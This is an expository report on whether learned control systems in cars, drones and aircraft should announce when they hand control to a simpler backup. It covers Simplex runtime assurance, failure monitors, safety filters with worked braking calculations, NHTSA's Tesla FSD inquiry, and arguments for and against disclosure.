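# Should a learned control system announce when it falls back to a simpler component?

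## What a fallback is and what announcing it means

A fallback in a control system is the transfer of a task from the component that normally performs it to something simpler or more cautious. Cars, aircraft, medical devices and online AI services now contain learned components, whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it by hand. Nobody can check a learned component against every situation it will meet, so designers often add a simpler one as a backup. The transfer may take a fraction of a second and change nothing that a person can see or feel. Engineers, accident investigators, psychologists and regulators have all gathered evidence on whether, when and how the system should report the transfer to that person.

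Suppose a neural network is steering a car from camera images on a motorway late in the afternoon. The road bends towards the sun, glare washes out the lane markings, and the network's estimate of the lane becomes unreliable. Separate software detects this and passes the steering to a simple controller, which holds the car in its lane and keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Half a minute later the glare has gone and the network is steering again, and the driver has felt neither switch.

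The neural network is the learned component, the software that registered the drop is the monitor, the mechanism that transferred control is the switch, and the simple controller is the baseline controller. Control engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), they proposed it for trying out new and complicated controllers on safety-critical systems and for replacing control software while a system is running. Its use with neural networks came later. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still builds on this architecture, on the grounds that no amount of design, testing and verification before deployment can guarantee that a learned system will encounter only situations its designers anticipated.

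The baseline controller is usually hand-written and better verified than the component it backs up, but it doesn't have to be. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) replaces advance proof of the baseline controller with runtime checks, so even a neural network could serve as the baseline.

Such systems are already on sale. NVIDIA says the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses an end-to-end AI stack for core driving and runs a classical safety stack in parallel. At the CES trade show, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that an evaluator returns control to a "simpler, safer guardrail system" when confidence is low, according to TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* (2026).

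In a Simplex design, the backup takes over all at once, whereas other safety filters correct the primary controller's commands gradually. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) treats this difference as critical. A system can announce a sudden switch when it happens, but with gradual correction there may be no single event to announce, because the filter takes on a growing share of the control.

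### Where the task goes

When a learned component stops handling a task, one of four things can happen. A simpler controller may take over, as in the glare example and in Auto GCAS, which keeps military aircraft from flying into the ground. The backup in Auto GCAS is a fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull. In an online AI service, a less capable model may answer the request instead of the model the user chose. A person may take over the task. Or the system may safely abandon the task and stop.

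The car industry's standard vocabulary covers only part of this. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sets out the "levels" of automated driving, defines fallback as a response either by the user, who drives on or stops the vehicle, or by the automated system, which stops it. FAME's *Driving automation fallback* (2025) takes a definition with the same two branches from a 2022 ISO specification. The response can be triggered by a failure that prevents the system from doing its part of the driving reliably, or by departure from its operating limits. These limits, which the standard calls the "operational design domain", are the conditions the system was designed for, such as fair weather, daylight or a motorway with clear lane lines. The standard calls the stopped state the "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers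 the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. In one of SAE International's examples, a driverless car with a failed system switches on its hazard flashers, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and summons help.

A simple controller that keeps driving without announcing it fits neither branch. The closest case in the standard is an example of a highway feature whose operating limits require visible lane lines. When the lines are obscured for a short stretch, the feature continues by using other sensors, a digital map or the position of the vehicle in front. A little later the lines disappear for longer, and the system then asks the person in the driver's seat to take over. SAE International does not count every such brief change as a departure from the operating limits, so the first episode is ordinary driving and prompts no takeover request. This report uses "fallback" more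 broadly, for any of the four transfers, because the dispute is about the unannounced ones.

### Detected or undetected, disclosed or undisclosed

A fallback is silent when the system registers it but does not report it to the person in charge, and disclosed when the system does report it. In an undetected failure, the learned component has degraded but the monitor has not registered it, so the system has nothing to report.

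| | The operator receives a report | The operator receives no report |
|---|---|---|
| **The monitor detects the degradation** | Disclosed fallback: the baseline controller steers and the dashboard shows it | Silent fallback: the baseline controller steers and the dashboard looks normal |
| **The monitor does not detect it** | The system cannot report this particular failure; the operator may learn of it from a standing warning, from another person or from the feel of the vehicle | Undetected failure: the learned component steers on bad data and the dashboard looks normal |

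The two cells on the right feel the same to the driver. In both, the car is moving, the display has not changed, and the driver is wrong about what the car can do at that moment. The remedies, however, have little in common. An undetected failure calls for a better sensor, more training data or a more sensitive monitor. A better warning light would not help, because there is no signal to switch it on. In a silent fallback, the signal already exists inside the machine, and the remaining question is who should receive it.

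The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) makes the same distinction in its open investigation of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's camera-only driver-assistance system, over nine crashes in glare, fog or dust. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA found that the system had failed to detect the poor visibility, had alerted the driver only immediately before the crash, or both. FSD's backup is the driver, so these are not cases of a baseline controller taking over silently, but they show how differently investigators treat the two faults. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks for the size of the monitor's training sets, its cutoff points, and its counts of correct and mistaken triggers. For the alerts, it asks about colour, loudness, duration, whether the driver can swipe them away, and the human-factors studies behind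 them.

Those counts involve two kinds of error. A missed detection is a degradation that the monitor fails to catch, and it puts the car in the bottom row of the table. A false alarm is a trigger or an alert that occurs while the learned component is working adequately. False alarms have no cell in the table because it covers only cases where something has gone wrong, but any system that announces its fallbacks will produce some, and the driver cannot always tell them from correct alerts.

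The table also leaves out timing. NHTSA asked Tesla to break each episode into intervals: from the obstruction coming into view to the system recognising it; from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage; from first detection to any alert; and from the alert to disengagement. A long first interval is a fault in the monitor. A long interval between detection and alert is a period of silent degradation, and an alert one second before impact is nominally disclosure but comes too late to be useful.

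### Forms of announcement and who receives them

The weakest form of announcement is a status light or icon, which shows the current mode to anyone who looks. An alert interrupts the operator by flashing, sounding or vibrating when the mode changes. A takeover request is an alert telling the operator to take control, usually within a stated time. A reliability display continuously shows how well the automation is coping, and its reading may fall for minutes before any switch occurs. A log entry records the change, but the operator may read it only later or not at all.

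The same message can move up or down this scale even if what the system detects stays the same. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, so drivers could notice it only by looking at the screen. NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain the change and to provide any tests of how it affected drivers' ability to recognise that they had to intervene.

An announcement can go to the operator (the driver, pilot, patient or user who supervises the system and may have to act) or to a remote supervisor. SAE International describes a driverless car that stops for an object that appears too large to drive over; a person at a distance looks through its cameras, sees an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. Other machines can use the information too. For example, route-planning software can lower the speed because the steering has lost a sensor. Auditors and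 regulators later need records of it. NHTSA asked Tesla to sort its degraded-visibility alerts into visual, visual plus audible, and "non-driver facing", so the agency allows for a system that registers a problem and reports it somewhere other than to the driver. A fallback reported only in that way counts as silent here, even if engineers can later read every detail of it.

Records can also be incomplete. NHTSA noted that limits in Tesla's internal data and labelling had prevented crashes with FSD engaged from being identified consistently, and that crashes may have been under-reported as a result.

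### Three human roles

The possible effect of an announcement depends on what the person was doing before it. Under the SAE levels, the person is a continuous supervisor at Level 2, on call at Level 3, and a passenger at Level 4. These are the roles the design assigns, regardless of what the person is doing, so a Level 2 driver who doesn't watch the road is still supposed to be watching it.

At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver watches the road throughout and steps in unprompted. At Level 3 the system monitors the road. The person in the driver's seat need not supervise it but has to be "receptive", which SAE International compares to hearing a fire alarm or a telephone without necessarily having monitored it. After a takeover request, the system keeps driving for at least several seconds so that this person can take over. At Level 4 the system performs the fallback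 and reaches a minimal risk condition without help, so everyone inside is a passenger and may be asleep. A Level 4 car can still suggest that a passenger drive on where the motorway ends, but SAE International does not count this as a takeover request, because nothing bad happens if the passenger ignores it.

Six carmakers worked out what these roles imply for the interface in a joint research project that began in 2013. Tellis presented the project's results for Ford in *Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*, which uses the same hazard as an example at all three levels. In it, a traffic-jam system encounters a disabled vehicle or fallen debris that is outside its operating limits.

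| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the person | Continuous supervisor | On call to take over | Passenger |
| Who watches the road | The driver | The system | The system |
| Who performs the fallback | The driver | The person on call | The system |
| What happens at the debris | The driver has to see it; the system need not recognise it | The system informs the driver early enough to take over | The system finds a safe place to stop and informs the driver that it is leaving its limits |

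In principle, then, a Level 2 driver hardly needs an announcement, a Level 3 driver must have one, and a Level 4 passenger can be given one as a courtesy. The Level 2 claim is doubtful, because requiring the driver to watch constantly does not ensure that the driver will. NHTSA wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system could not handle the conditions, or that they had to avoid the hazard themselves. Level 3 also remains unsolved, since Tellis writes that the interface for bringing an inattentive driver back to the road "requires invention".

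The roles apply loosely in other fields. An airline pilot supervises an autopilot. A patient with an automated insulin pump is on call for its alarms, often while asleep. Someone who asks an AI service a question has no task to take over but must judge the answer.

### The question

After a fallback, the car is in degraded operation, meaning it keeps driving with less capability or less margin for error than usual. Suppose the simple controller in the opening example can stay in its lane and keep its distance but cannot steer around debris. A driver who believes the neural network is still steering will wait for it to avoid the debris. A false belief about which mode or component is in control is called mode confusion, and a silent fallback makes it more likely. The aim of an announcement is calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches what the system can do at that moment. A driver with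 calibrated trust would watch the road more closely for that half minute and then relax again.

It does not follow that the announcement makes anyone safer. The driver may miss it, misread it, or seize the wheel from a controller that was coping. So the question is a conditional one. Given that the fallback has happened, does telling the operator make the outcome safer? In symbols, it is whether

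P(harm | fallback, announcement) < P(harm | fallback, no announcement)

with the same monitor, the same switch, the same baseline controller and the same road on both sides.

Holding those things fixed rules out some evidence that seems relevant. A crash in which the monitor detected nothing shows the harm a bad monitor can do, and an announcement could not have changed the outcome. An experiment that shuts off the automation with no fallback compares warned and unwarned drivers in a car that nobody is steering. The warning will look valuable there, but the result may not apply to a car that a baseline controller is steering adequately. Harm also has to include effects on later trips, since a driver who has received twenty announcements may respond differently to the next one, and a driver who has never received one may not know that the car has a weaker mode.

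## How a system detects failure in its learned part and hands over

A system can announce a fallback only after its monitor triggers one, so the monitor's rule determines the earliest moment an operator could learn of it. Control engineers have worked out such rules in mathematical detail for the Simplex architecture and related designs. They call this approach runtime assurance.

Abate, Feron and Coogan point out in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) that a monitor alone can notify an operator of a suspected fault but cannot intervene, and that by the time it detects a coming violation, a moving machine may be in a state where no command can prevent it. Runtime assurance therefore hands control directly to the baseline controller, without waiting for a person and early enough for that controller to prevent the violation.

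### The switching rule

A Simplex system repeats the same four steps many times a second:

1. Sensors and estimation software produce the machine's current state, such as its position, speed and heading.
2. The learned component and the baseline controller each compute a command from that state.
3. The monitor tests the state against a rule and selects one of the two controllers.
4. The switch passes on the selected controller's command and blocks the other.

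The interval between two checks is the decision period, written Δ.

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) gives an exact rule for the third step, developed for a surveillance drone whose flight software could include third-party code and neural networks. To apply the rule, an engineer needs to know which commands that software can issue, but not how it chooses them. The rule uses a safe set, which contains every state the machine is allowed to be in, and a smaller inner set of states within it.

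- While the learned component is in control, switch to the baseline controller if any state that the machine could reach within 2Δ lies outside the safe set.
- While the baseline controller is in control, return to the learned component if the current state lies in the inner set.
- Otherwise change nothing.

"Could reach" covers every command the machine can carry out, including ones a working learned component would never give. This calculation, called reachability analysis, extends two periods ahead because one period may pass before the next check and another before the baseline controller issues its first command.

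### A braking example

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The monitor checks the state every 0.1 s, the baseline controller can brake at 5 m/s², and the worst thing the learned component can do is accelerate at 2 m/s². The safe set contains every combination of speed and distance from which the baseline controller can still stop in time. Looking two periods ahead, the monitor has to allow for the following:

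- distance covered in 0.2 s: 20 × 0.2 + ½ × 2 × 0.2² = 4.04 m
- speed at the end of it: 20 + 2 × 0.2 = 20.4 m/s
- braking distance from that speed: 20.4² / (2 × 5) = 41.6 m
- distance at which to switch: 4.04 + 41.6 ≈ 45.7 m

Braking from 20 m/s takes 40 m, so the other 5.7 m covers the two periods in which the learned component might act in the worst possible way. A slower monitor needs a bigger margin. With a decision period of 0.5 s, the same calculation gives a total of 69.4 m.

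The monitor can switch too late if the engineer defines the safe set too broadly. If the set included every state short of a collision, the monitor would leave the learned component in control until the car was 4.04 m from the obstacle, because only then could a collision happen within 0.2 s. By that point, no brakes could prevent it. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, show that this popular kind of look-ahead can fail however far ahead it extends, since one can always construct a machine that takes one step longer to reach its unavoidable crash. They propose switching at the edge of a "recoverable set" of states, which contains no collision and which the machine never leaves while the baseline controller is driving. Desai and colleagues' theorem requires the same property, and the safe set in the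 braking example has it.

The inner set determines when the learned component can take back control. Suppose the car has just crossed the 45.7 m line and the baseline controller brakes at once. After 0.1 s the car is doing 19.5 m/s and is 43.7 m from the obstacle. The switching distance at that lower speed is 43.5 m, so the car is back on the permitted side by about 14 cm. If that were enough to return control, the learned component would take over, perhaps accelerate, and trigger the switch again at the next check. Control would switch ten times a second, and any dashboard light connected to the switch would flicker at the same rate.

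Suppose the inner set requires 5 m more than the switching distance. The baseline controller then brakes for about 3.6 s, slowing the car to roughly 2 m/s, before it hands back control. Even if the learned component then accelerated as hard as it could, about a second would pass before the next switch. A thermostat avoids rapid cycling in the same way, by switching the heating on at one temperature and off at a higher one.

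The theorem guarantees only that the learned component keeps control for at least one decision period after each return. It requires that no command can take the machine from the inner set out of the safe set within two decision periods (2Δ). Whether the learned component is sure to keep control for longer depends on how much smaller the designer makes the inner set. For obstacle avoidance, Desai and colleagues chose the largest inner set the condition permits, so the learned component lost and regained control at the same boundary, and only the one-period minimum remained. For the battery, they set the two thresholds far apart. The drone lands when its charge might not cover the worst possible discharge over the next two periods plus a landing, and the normal planner regains control only above 85% charge. Desai and colleagues warn that combining a short decision period with a large inner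 set makes frequent switching more likely, and they leave the choice to the programmer.

### Monitors for the learned component

The braking calculation depends on its starting distance and speed being correct. Desai and colleagues also trust the software that estimates their drone's state, and their test city has stationary obstacles, a complete map and no wind. In the glare example, however, the lane estimate itself has failed. Reachability analysis cannot detect an error in the state it starts from, so a car with learned perception needs additional monitors.

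Many monitors test whether an input resembles the training data, which engineers call out-of-distribution detection. These monitors can miss failures on ordinary inputs, such as when a detector overlooks a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked van, which is a common sight. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested such monitors on YOLOv8, an object detector, with 2,693 photographs of people. Without a monitor, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people. With each of three out-of-distribution monitors rejecting images it rated unsafe, at a false-positive rate of 5%, YOLOv8 found only 65.1% to 65.5% of the people in the remaining images. Most of the images in which it missed someone evidently did not look unusual.

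A monitor can instead learn from the detector's past failures. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) summarised a lidar-based detector's internal activity over four successive frames and trained a small network to predict from it whether the detector was missing a road user in the corridor up to 50 m ahead. They tested the monitor on 6,019 frames of recorded driving, about 15% of which contained such a miss. To catch half the misses, it had to flag 24% of the frames without one; to catch 80%, it had to flag 50% of those frames, and to catch 95%, it had to flag 76%. On a ranking score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the monitor scored 0.704, while a simple measure of how far a frame lay from trouble-free training frames scored 0.617. Yatbaz and colleagues offer the monitor as a lightweight supervisory signal and do not claim that it could assure safety alone.

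They also tried using the detector's own confidence as a warning sign, but it scored 0.436, which is worse than chance. This is probably because busy scenes contain both more objects to miss and more that the detector finds with high confidence. An object the detector misses entirely has no confidence score. NVIDIA describes an evaluator that hands over "when confidence is low", but readers can therefore tell little about its reliability without knowing how it measures confidence.

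These monitors can react in the frame where the failure occurs, but a single frame is weak evidence, and collecting more frames takes time. The driving data in the *TRIM* experiment are labeled only twice a second, so a four-frame window spans 1.5 s, during which the car in the braking example travels 30 m. A version of the monitor that predicted misses half a second ahead did about as well as the version for the current frame. This looks like useful advance warning, but Yatbaz and colleagues caution that some of it may come from misses that had already begun and continued.

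Another approach is to compare two models and treat disagreement as a sign of trouble. The monitor that Zimmermann and colleagues propose compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model trained separately on a very large collection of images, and rejects the image when the two diverge. In the images it accepted, the detector found 84.5% of the people, a far larger gain than the unfamiliar-input monitors achieved. The detector still missed about one person in six, and the percentage does not show how many images the monitor had to reject to reach it. The monitor's advantage was smaller in rain, snow and fog, where the detector found 71.4% of the people, against 67% to 68% with the unfamiliar-input monitors. On line drawings, two of those monitors did better.

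Comparing two models' outputs cannot reveal an error that both models make. For example, two networks reading the same camera both lose a lane line in glare. A second kind of sensor would help, but Yatbaz and colleagues note that adding sensors purely for monitoring is not always affordable in production vehicles. The comparison also checks only the current image, so it gives no warning of an error in the next one.

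A system can also compare what it predicted with what then happened. If the software predicted that the car in front would hold its speed and the car braked, the difference is a measurable error. One such error means little, so the monitor has to accumulate them. The classical method, CUSUM, keeps a running total:

total now = max(0, previous total + log [g(error) / f(error)])

Here f(error) is how likely an error of that size is in normal operation, and g(error) is how likely it is after something has gone wrong. The monitor triggers when the total passes a threshold. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) treats this trade-off as the central design choice. The user sets the tolerable rate of false alarms, and the method then minimises the delay.

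The delay also depends on how well the designer can describe the failure in advance. In *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), detection took an average of 8.2 time steps when the monitor had an exact model of the errors after the change and 12.4 when it had none, while the false-alarm rate stayed stable. If the monitor ran at ten steps a second, 12.4 steps would take 1.24 s, and the car in the braking example would travel almost 25 m in that time. The method always detects failures late because it can measure a prediction error only after the real movement has happened. It also misses anything the software made no prediction about. If the object detector overlooks a pedestrian, for example, there is no predicted path to compare with the real one.

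Limits on the physical state, which the SOTER rule uses, are the easiest kind of monitor to verify. With a good model of the vehicle, they can look ahead and trigger the switch before the danger arrives. But they detect only the dangers that the designer wrote into the safe set. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested this with faults that left each movement safe but made the journey impossible, for example by using up the time needed to reach the goal. A monitor that projected only the vehicle's physical state forward detected none of them. One that checked the mission's current state detected 41% and triggered about 30 fallbacks on average, yet the mission succeeded no more often than without a monitor (44% in both cases), probably because the lost time could no longer be made up once the fault showed in the current state.

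Lateness is hard to compare across these methods because researchers score it differently. *ReAP* (2026), which deals with failure monitors for robots, divides the time of the first alarm by the length of the failed run, counts a missed failure as 1, and takes the average. This sensibly gives an alarm in the last moments of a run almost the same score as no alarm. But the score measures time since the start of the run, and a handover depends on how much time the operator or baseline controller has left.

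No single family covers the opening example. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a learned system needs checks on its sensor data, surroundings, data flow, response time and outputs, as well as on unfamiliar inputs. Adding monitors catches more failures, but if any one of them can trigger a fallback, it also causes more false alarms and therefore more unnecessary announcements. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes that each learned component should explicitly output "unknown" or "degraded" when its working assumptions fail, together with its confidence and the origin of its data. In that proposal, the signal goes to other parts of the software, but sending it to the driver as well is technically a small step.

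### Filters that correct commands gradually

Safety filters, which have no switch, change each of the learned component's commands only as much as safety requires. Abate and Coogan (2020), in *Enforcing Safety at Runtime for Systems with Disturbances*, describe the standard form. The engineer writes a function h of the machine's state that is zero at the edge of the safe set and positive inside it, so that h measures the remaining margin. At each instant the filter picks the command u that solves

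minimise ‖u − u_learned‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where u_learned is the command from the learned component and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The constraint limits how fast the margin may shrink. Far from the edge it may shrink quickly, and at the edge it may not shrink at all. Whenever the learned component's command already meets the constraint, the filter passes it on unchanged.

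For the braking example, h can be the distance to the obstacle minus the distance needed to stop, d − v²/10. If α(h) is simply h per second, the constraint works out as a cap on acceleration:

a ≤ 5 × (h/v − 1)

At 20 m/s and 68 m from the obstacle, the cap on acceleration is 2 m/s², which is the car's maximum, so the filter has no effect. At 60 m the cap is zero and the car may no longer accelerate. At 52 m it must brake at 2 m/s² or more, and at 40 m it must brake at the full 5 m/s². If the learned component keeps commanding a steady speed, the correction starts at zero at 60 m and grows smoothly.

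A designer who wants the filter to trigger an alert must therefore choose how large a correction should set it off. If any correction did, the alert would sound for changes that no passenger could feel. A threshold of 1 m/s² would trigger the alert at about 56 m, a fifth of a second after the filter began to act, and a higher threshold would trigger it later.

The size of the correction is also a questionable thing to report, because it measures how far the filter's command differs from the learned component's, not how close the car is to danger. If the learned component brakes at 2 m/s² by itself at 52 m, the correction is zero, though the margin is the same as when the filter has to brake. A designer could tie the alert to h instead. The driver would then be warned of a small margin whichever component was responding to it, but would not learn that the learned component had stopped responding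 properly. Either alert needs separate thresholds for switching on and off, or it will flicker when the correction or h hovers around a single threshold.

Abate and Coogan extend the filter to machines subject to disturbances such as gusts of wind. Their constraint has to hold for every disturbance within a bound the engineer sets, and they demonstrate the method on a line of vehicles that must keep their distance from one another. The design still requires a backup controller that can bring the machine back to a region already proved safe, although the filter never switches over to it completely.

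### What the proof covers

Desai and colleagues prove that if one of two conditions holds when the system starts, one of them holds for as long as it runs. Either the baseline controller is in control and the state is in the safe set, or the learned component is in control and no command could take the machine out of the safe set within one decision period.

The proof goes from one check to the next. If the learned component keeps control after a check, the look-ahead has just confirmed that the machine will be safe for two periods, and the next check comes within one. If the baseline controller takes over, the previous check left enough time for it to run at least once before the machine could leave the safe set, and by assumption the machine stays inside from then on. If the learned component regains control, the machine is in the inner set, where it is safe for two periods under any command.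 The learned component acts only in these cases, and none of them depends on the quality of its decisions, so the proof applies equally to a neural network and to the conventional autopilot software that the drone used in many of the tests.

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The model of the vehicle is correct, so that the calculated set of reachable states includes every state the real vehicle could reach.
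- The sensors and estimation software report the true state within known bounds.
- The baseline controller keeps the machine in the safe set from every state in that set.
- Every command from the learned component belongs to the list that the engineer assumed.
- The monitor and both controllers run on time.

The last condition is the one that failed in testing. Desai and colleagues ran the drone in simulation for 104 hours over about 1,500 km. The baseline controllers took over 109 times and averted potential failures. The drone also crashed 34 times, and each time the monitor had ordered the switch but the operating system had not run the baseline controller soon enough. The researchers expect an operating system with guaranteed timing to prevent such crashes, but they had not tested one.

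The vehicle model can fail in a similar way. Suppose the road in the braking example is wet and the brakes deliver 3 m/s² instead of 5. The monitor still switches at 45.7 m. In the worst case, the car then needs 69.4 m to stop from 20.4 m/s but has only 41.6 m left. It hits the obstacle at about 13 m/s (46 km/h), even though the monitor followed its rule correctly. An alert at the moment of the switch would reach the driver less than three seconds before impact. Pressing the brake pedal harder would not help on that surface, so the driver could only steer.

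The theorem does not include an operator. While its assumptions hold, the car stays in the safe set whether or not the dashboard shows the fallback, so there is no safety reason under the theorem to show it. If an assumption fails, the theorem guarantees nothing, and a driver who knows that the car is on its baseline controller may be the only remaining protection. Control theory does not address whether the driver can use that knowledge in time.

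The guarantee applies only while the baseline controller is driving. A driver who hears an alert and seizes the wheel replaces that controller with an unverified one when the safety margin is smallest. Abate and colleagues observe that a human operator fits their definition of a "performance controller", the unverified part that the safety mechanism supervises. The car could therefore pass the driver's commands through the same monitor as the network's. The guarantee would then still hold after the driver took over, but the car would sometimes overrule the driver, including on a wet road where the driver is right and the vehicle model is wrong.

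### What caution costs

The baseline controller could fly the drone all the time if safety were the only aim, but it is slower. In one test, Desai and colleagues had the drone fly a fixed course between four points. It took 10 s on average with the advanced controller alone, 24 s with the baseline controller alone, and 14 s with the switching rule. The advanced controller sometimes hit obstacles when used alone. In the 104 hours of simulation, the advanced controllers were in control more than 96% of the time. A shorter decision period would reduce the slowdown, while a longer one would push the switching boundary further from each obstacle and leave more of the city to the baseline controller.

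The loss is greater for other machines. Miller and colleagues compared a switch based on reachability analysis with one that a neural network learned by trial and error, with a heavy penalty for violating safety. The main controllers in these simulations were hand-written, so the switch was the learned part. The table gives the share of time each switch left the main controller in charge, averaged over 100 randomised trials in which neither switch violated safety.

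| Scenario | Reachability switch | Learned switch |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control behind another car | 19.5% | 65.3% |
| Vehicle following a leader on a circular path | 7.4% | 56.6% |
| The same with an obstacle in the way | 77.9% | 52.5% |
| Aircraft following a leader among obstacles | 48.1% | 89.0% |
| Four aircraft following a leader in formation | 53.8% | 46.8% |

Reachability analysis is cautious because it adds up worst cases, many of which cannot happen together. It can also be slow. A single decision for the formation took 876 ms on a laptop-class processor, far longer than the decision period in the braking example, while the learned switch needed about 6 ms. But the learned switch did worse in two of the five scenarios, and the case for its safety is weaker. Miller and colleagues prove that the best possible policy under their penalty is safe whenever a safe policy exists,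 but a trained network only approximates that policy, so the evidence that a particular network is safe is that it passed its trials.

In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) train a switch that decides when to hand a six-rotor drone over to a baseline controller, which irreversibly cuts the motors and opens a parachute. The switch learns from a penalty of 1 for leaving the permitted area and a penalty of α for opening the parachute. Raising α makes the drone more likely to fly on in doubtful cases, while lowering it ends more missions that the drone could have completed. They kept the switch to a simple weighted sum of a few measurements, such as velocity, wind and distance to the boundary, so that engineers could check it.

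These choices also determine how often the system has a fallback to announce. The parachute opens at most once per flight. The surveillance drone's baseline controllers took over about once an hour. In the cruise-control scenario with the reachability switch, the baseline controller drove about 80% of the time, so a light that stayed on during each fallback would be on for most of the journey.

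## When an announcement helps, in theory

The proof behind the switching rule does not include an operator, so it gives no reason for or against announcing a fallback. Most of the arguments come from decision theory and research on alarms, which treat an alert as an action that has drawbacks and compare its likely results with those of staying silent.

### The case for disclosure

The argument for telling the operator has three premises:

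- The operator plans around what the system can do.
- The fallback changes what the system can do.
- The operator can act on the news in time.

If all of these are true, an operator who hasn't heard about the fallback will carry on with a plan that the system can no longer support. An announcement gives the operator a chance to change the plan.

Operators plan around a system's abilities even when they seem to be doing nothing. A driver who looks away from the road for five seconds has decided that the car can cope for that long. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reports that the safety researcher Nancy Leveson found that control often degrades when the people in charge have an outdated idea of the system. She was describing slow changes, but a fallback can make a driver's idea of the car wrong in a fraction of a second and right again half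 a minute later.

Someone with no plan to change, such as a sleeping passenger in a Level 4 car, gains nothing from learning of a fallback, and neither does an operator who already knows. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (2011), which describes software that alerts the commander of a team of soldiers and robots, assigns zero value to information the commander already has. But it values the alert separately, because an alert also directs attention. Repeating information can therefore be worthwhile if the commander seems to have forgotten it just before a decision that depends on it. The software also alerts the commander when events trigger a contingency plan, which is similar to a fallback.

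Most fallbacks change what the system can do. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) notes that designers often sacrifice performance to make fallback controllers safe. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a robot's degraded mode needs explicit limits on what it can do, and designers should not treat it as normal operation with worse performance. Those limits would also make the announcement more useful, since "cannot steer around obstacles" helps a driver more than "degraded". *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* lists a similar requirement for the F-16's ground-avoidance system, Auto GCAS, which must inform the pilot when the aircraft is flying too slowly for an automatic recovery, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

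Time is the harder condition to meet. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, describes the trade-off for collision warnings. An earlier warning gives the driver a better chance of avoiding the hazard but is more likely to be unnecessary, because the sensor may be wrong or the hazard may disappear. The designers of Auto GCAS chose to act late. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment the aircraft could still clear the ground. A pilot first warned at that point can do very little to avoid the danger.

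Unlike a collision warning, a fallback announcement can come before there is any hazard. If debris appears 20 seconds after the neural network hands the steering to the simpler component, the driver has had 20 seconds to start watching for it. If the debris is already close when the switch happens, the announcement is no better than a late collision warning.

### The case for silence

The opposite argument also has three premises:

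- The baseline controller is adequate.
- An alert can provoke an intervention that is worse than doing nothing.
- Frequent alerts lose their force.

Desai and colleagues' theorem assumes the first premise. *Safe and Efficient Switching Controller Design for Partially Observed Linear-Gaussian Systems* (2022) likewise assumes that engineers already have a fallback controller that keeps the system stable, and describes this as common in its field. The assumption matters because a naive fallback can create new hazards, as *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) warns. That paper proposes restricting how a robot moves in normal operation so that a safe fallback is always available. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that even stopping can be unsafe if the robot is balancing or supporting a person.

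Even if the baseline controller is safe by its own standard, supporters of disclosure can object that this standard may leave out something the operator is counting on, such as avoiding debris. The objection is weak when the fallback only slows the system down, as it did with Desai and colleagues' drone. An operator who did not know why the drone had slowed down would lose some time, but the drone would be no less safe.

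An experiment in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) gives some support to the worry about bad interventions. Sixty students sorted factory items into intact and defective by the length of a rectangle, while a red or green light showed an automatic classifier's verdict. The experiment measured accuracy as sensitivity, the ability to tell the two kinds of item apart. Students with a low sensitivity of 1.0 worked with a classifier that had a sensitivity of 2.3. Together they reached 2.0, so they would have done better by always following the light. These students had up to 30 seconds per item, faced no danger, and heard nothing about a switch, so the result shows only that people overrule a better machine even under easy conditions.

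A warning system can also make people less likely to take a required action than they would be without it. *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* calls this reactance.

How people respond to an announcement depends partly on what they are asked to do, and they need not be asked to take over. *Human-on-the-loop Resilient Control of InverterBased Resources Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) describes a control scheme for power sources that feed the electricity grid through inverters. When the equipment degrades, the operator estimates how much control has been lost, and the software uses that estimate to retune itself while it continues to do all the fast regulation. A bad estimate can make things worse, but the operator cannot take direct control in a panic.

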